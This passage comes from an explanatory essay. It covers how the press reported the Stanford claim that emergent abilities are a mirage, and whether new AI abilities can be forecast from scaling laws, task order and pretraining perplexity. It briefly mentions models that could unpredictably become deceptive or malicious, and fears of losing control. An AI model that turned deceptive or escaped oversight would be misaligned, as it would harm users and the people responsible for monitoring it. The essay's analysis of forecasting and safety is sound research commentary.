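Readers of The Decoder's article would have come away with roughly the right idea, that the best-known examples were in doubt and the general question was open. Quanta's readers would have learned, correctly, that experts disagreed. But Ornes leaves out the paper's denial, which is much the same as Tamkin's remark that not all jumps are a mirage. Without it, Tamkin's remark reads as a rejection of the paper, and readers would have thought the two sides were further apart than they were.

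WIRED ran the same article under a headline that the paper's text contradicts. Stanford HAI had made the headline's claim in nearly the same words ten months earlier, but WIRED's headline presented Ornes's account of a dispute as a result. Someone who read to the end would still have found all four objections. The subheading, which calls the jumps "neither surprising nor unpredictable", adds the claim that they were unsurprising. Ornes had written only that, according to the Stanford team, the abilities were neither unpredictable nor sudden, and Dyer had told him in 2023 that they had surprised people.

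Filings (2024), in *‘AI’ Large Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, shared only the headline and subheading of Quanta's article with readers of Sharper Iron, a Christian website, on 25 March. The same day, another member of the site added a passage from later in the article about how much the models had improved as they grew.

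## Can new abilities be predicted? What readers were told about AI risk

An ability can improve steeply with model size and still be predictable, if someone could have forecast the improvement from smaller models. Suppose that on some task a model's loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size, and that three small models have losses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The chance of getting a 20-token answer completely right is exp(−20 × loss), which is 2% for the largest model and almost zero for the others. On a short test, all three would probably score zero. But anyone who had measured their losses could extend the trend and forecast scores of 14%, 37% and 61% after the next three tenfold increases in size.

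Gradual improvement can also come as a surprise. If each generation of models got slightly better at writing fraudulent emails and nobody measured it, people wouldn't expect their eventual skill. CSET, the Georgetown policy center, likewise treats suddenness and unpredictability as separate parts of the usual claim about emergence. The 2023 coverage of AI's dangers didn't always distinguish the two.

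### What readers heard in 2023

The Stanford HAI article opens with an open letter in which more than 1,000 tech leaders called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". According to the article, Schaeffer thought the new paper might resolve the concern about unpredictability.

At the end of the article, its writer, Katharine Miller, makes a stronger claim than Schaeffer does. She says there is no need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Schaeffer says that AGI may still have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The subheading above both statements, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", uses "will" where he says "should".

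Schaeffer also told the institute there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This phrase describes an older meaning of emergence, from the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and markets. CSET points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because developers design only the network's structure and training procedure. The Stanford paper didn't test that idea, and its results about metrics have little bearing on it.

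The authors' joint email to Vice was more explicit about danger. They wrote that if abilities appeared all at once, a developer might have one trustworthy model, but the next "might (unpredictably) become toxic or deceptive or malicious". They gave this as one of the concerns that lead people to fear losing control of AI. They answered that capabilities had instead increased "gradually, and in predictable ways".

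That doesn't fully address the fear. The paper tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems, which don't show whether a model will deceive its users. A model could also become dangerous gradually. The finding weakens one reason to expect trouble without warning, but readers of the email could easily have thought it was more reassuring than that.

The New York Times used the paper for another purpose, in a long article about the tech industry's almost religious hopes and fears. *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here* (Streitfeld, 2023) gives the paper two paragraphs, straight after a passage on Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and whose researchers had found "many traits of intelligence" in an OpenAI model. The article only paraphrases Schaeffer, as saying that some researchers had painted an inaccurate picture of emergent abilities. Streitfeld then writes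 that the paper attributed these abilities to "errors in measurement", and that researchers were in effect "seeing what they want to see".

The Times used the paper as evidence of hype and didn't connect it to the question of whether anyone could foresee powerful AI. "Errors" is too strong, though, because the paper's authors had told Vice that both metrics in their baseball example were valid.

The dispute also reached Congress. According to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that the 2022 paper on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the Stanford paper, a stronger claim than the Stanford authors made.

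### From smooth scores to foreseeable AI

None of these articles explains how a finding about test scores could show that AGI will be foreseeable. The argument seems to need at least four premises:

1. Some measure of the ability improves smoothly as models grow.
2. Researchers know which measure that is before they train the larger model.
3. The trend in that measure continues in the larger model.
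4. Someone tests for the ability that matters.

Smooth measures exist for some tasks, such as the arithmetic in the Stanford paper, but are harder to find for others. Even continuous metrics stayed at the level of guessing for a long time on the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied. CSET gives a more worrying example. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models didn't seem to help. It is not obvious what to measure in smaller models to forecast when that result will change.

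Forecasters also need to know in advance which metric to use, and the Stanford team devised its smooth metrics only after other researchers had found the jumps. Tianshi Li objected in Quanta that the paper doesn't specify which metrics will jump or when. She is only half right about "which", because the team did explain why a metric is likely to jump if it has a cutoff or needs many tokens to be right at once. But nobody can use that explanation to predict the model size at which the jump will come without already knowing how the error rate falls on that task. Choosing the wrong smooth metric would also mislead a forecaster, since a model can improve its Brier score just by hedging.

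Xia Hu's objection, that larger models may behave differently, applies to every attempt to extend a trend, and nobody can settle it before the larger model exists. Past forecasts have a mixed record. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. How much weight Hu's objection deserves probably depends on how far ahead one is forecasting.

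Finally, no one can forecast an ability that no one has thought to measure. Testing is also slow. Researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out the trials on biological weapons. A negative result is weak evidence of safety, because someone may later discover a prompt that brings the ability out.

It is reasonable to say "we should be able to see it coming" about a familiar skill with a known smooth measure, but much less reasonable to say it about AGI, which has no agreed measure.

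### Schaeffer's later work on prediction

Schaeffer's own research soon gave reasons for caution. In June 2024, he and eight co-authors posted *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* "Downstream" capabilities are the skills that tests measure, rather than the next-token prediction that models train on. According to Schaeffer's website, the paper found that the series of steps that produces an accuracy score weakens the link between performance and scale.

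Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. As models grow, the probability they give to the right option tends to rise fairly regularly, but an answer counts as correct only if that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong option. Suppose a small model gives the right option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with most of the remaining probability going to text that isn't among the options. If a larger model gives them 6% and 7%, the probability of the right option has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and those can rise or fall as a model learns which answers sound plausible.

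This complicates the 2023 paper's argument that the cutoff in multiple-choice grading was the problem and that a continuous metric would fix it. Even if the probability of the right answer follows a smooth trend, a forecaster may still not know how many questions the next model will get right.

Communications of the ACM garbled the result, telling readers that "performance typically degrades" if scoring is based only on correct answers and leaves out "incorrect data". The statistical link between performance and scale degrades, not performance itself. Ordinary accuracy already depends on the wrong options, but the mistake is to leave them out when forecasting.

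In the same article, Schaeffer calls it "essential to build models that behave in predictable ways", which sounds like a goal rather than something he thinks researchers have already achieved. He was similarly careful on the Imbue podcast, where he thought the question of emergence was still unsettled. He described the 2023 paper's biggest takeaway as advice that anyone who wants to predict a model's capabilities has to consider together how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have. That advice is closer to what the paper had shown than "we should be able to see it coming".

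In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead such predictions can reach. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026. It covers tests on which a model writes its own answer, so predictions don't have to account for listed wrong options. The team gave 128 grade-school math problems and 128 competition problems to eight Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved at different points in training.

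Their metric, pass-at-k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Repeated attempts reveal skills that a single attempt would miss. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on one try, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. This applies the 2023 point about small tests to forecasting.

One of their three scaling laws predicts the pass rate from C, the computing power used in training:

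−log(pass rate) = E + A/Cᵅ

E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α set how fast the rest shrinks. All three depend on k. To test the law, the team set aside the model trained with the most computing and tried to predict its score on the grade-school problems from models trained with less. For 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing. The error then settled at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so if the true pass rate were 5%, a typical forecast would be near 3.7% or 6.7%. For 10,000 attempts, the forecasts needed models with about a thirtieth of the target's computing.

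A second law, which treats parameters and training text separately, fitted the existing models better but did not predict much better. The third uses the probability that a model gives to a worked solution written in advance. Its fitted numbers stayed stable even when the team used models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider promising for long-range forecasts. But its predictions were only about as accurate as those of the other laws, and applying it to a model that doesn't exist yet would require first forecasting the probability that model will give to the worked solutions.

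These results are useful, but they come from favorable conditions. The models all belong to one family, the test problems were known beforehand, and the target used less than a tenth of the computing at which MMLU scores first rose above guessing in the 2022 paper. The law also describes only one way of training. At the low end of k, the fitted E is about 2. Taken literally, this means that no amount of computing would raise this family's pass rate above about 14%, but later models with different training do far better on the same grade-school problems.

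### The order of skills and the level of loss

The order in which models learn skills may be easier to forecast than the timing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through their training and tested them on 91 tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple steps, such as making that change and then writing the result in capitals. The researchers counted a skill as learned once a model passed a fixed level of accuracy.

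Copying came first, then logic and simple world knowledge, then multistep arithmetic. The rank correlation of this order between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. (The researchers count 45 pairs, although nine models make only 36.) Combined tasks mostly appeared after the skills they were built from, so a developer who sees a model master the components has some warning that the combination may be next. But the timing of each skill still varied from model to model. The agreement also holds only when researchers use fixed accuracy levels, not when they measure each skill against the model's own best score.

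Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks they had held back, using tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match). However, the method needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can only reconstruct how existing skills developed, not predict new ones.

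On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, tied new abilities to a single measure of progress, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and discloses OpenAI's own figures as log-perplexities, which are the same as average loss per token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that this measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks models' perceived real-world performance.

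The levels below come from the Chinese news site Huxiu's account of the essay, *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). The middle column converts each level into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
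| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Possibly another transformation, of unknown kind |

The mathematical results are a good test of the 2023 reassurance. OpenAI had a continuous measure of progress, and it was testing for the right ability, having given its models open problems for more than a year. Yet when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began arriving one after another, and staff with a background in mathematics found it almost surreal. OpenAI apparently could not tell beforehand which level of loss would bring which ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied to the essay that "not one soul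 upon the Earth" had predicted this. The abilities that the next level will bring are no clearer, and Huxiu adds that current tests may not even cover them.

The date at which a given level arrives has also been hard to forecast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace, but takes about one at the new pace. Scaling laws could still hold, because they relate loss to computing power and OpenAI's graph shows only dates. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend in the curve may be an artifact of measurement, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would still have been badly wrong.

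Loss also doesn't reflect everything a model learns. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, when they learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open models with the same perplexity, general capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models, though he is unsure whether this holds for closed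 models.

In 2023 the Stanford authors offered gradual improvement as a reason to worry less about losing control. Pachocki draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a measure of the same kind. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. He also admits that the measure has weaknesses, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four of them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. One is that perplexity is far removed from any test a developer could act on. A developer can't tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 which new ability to look for.
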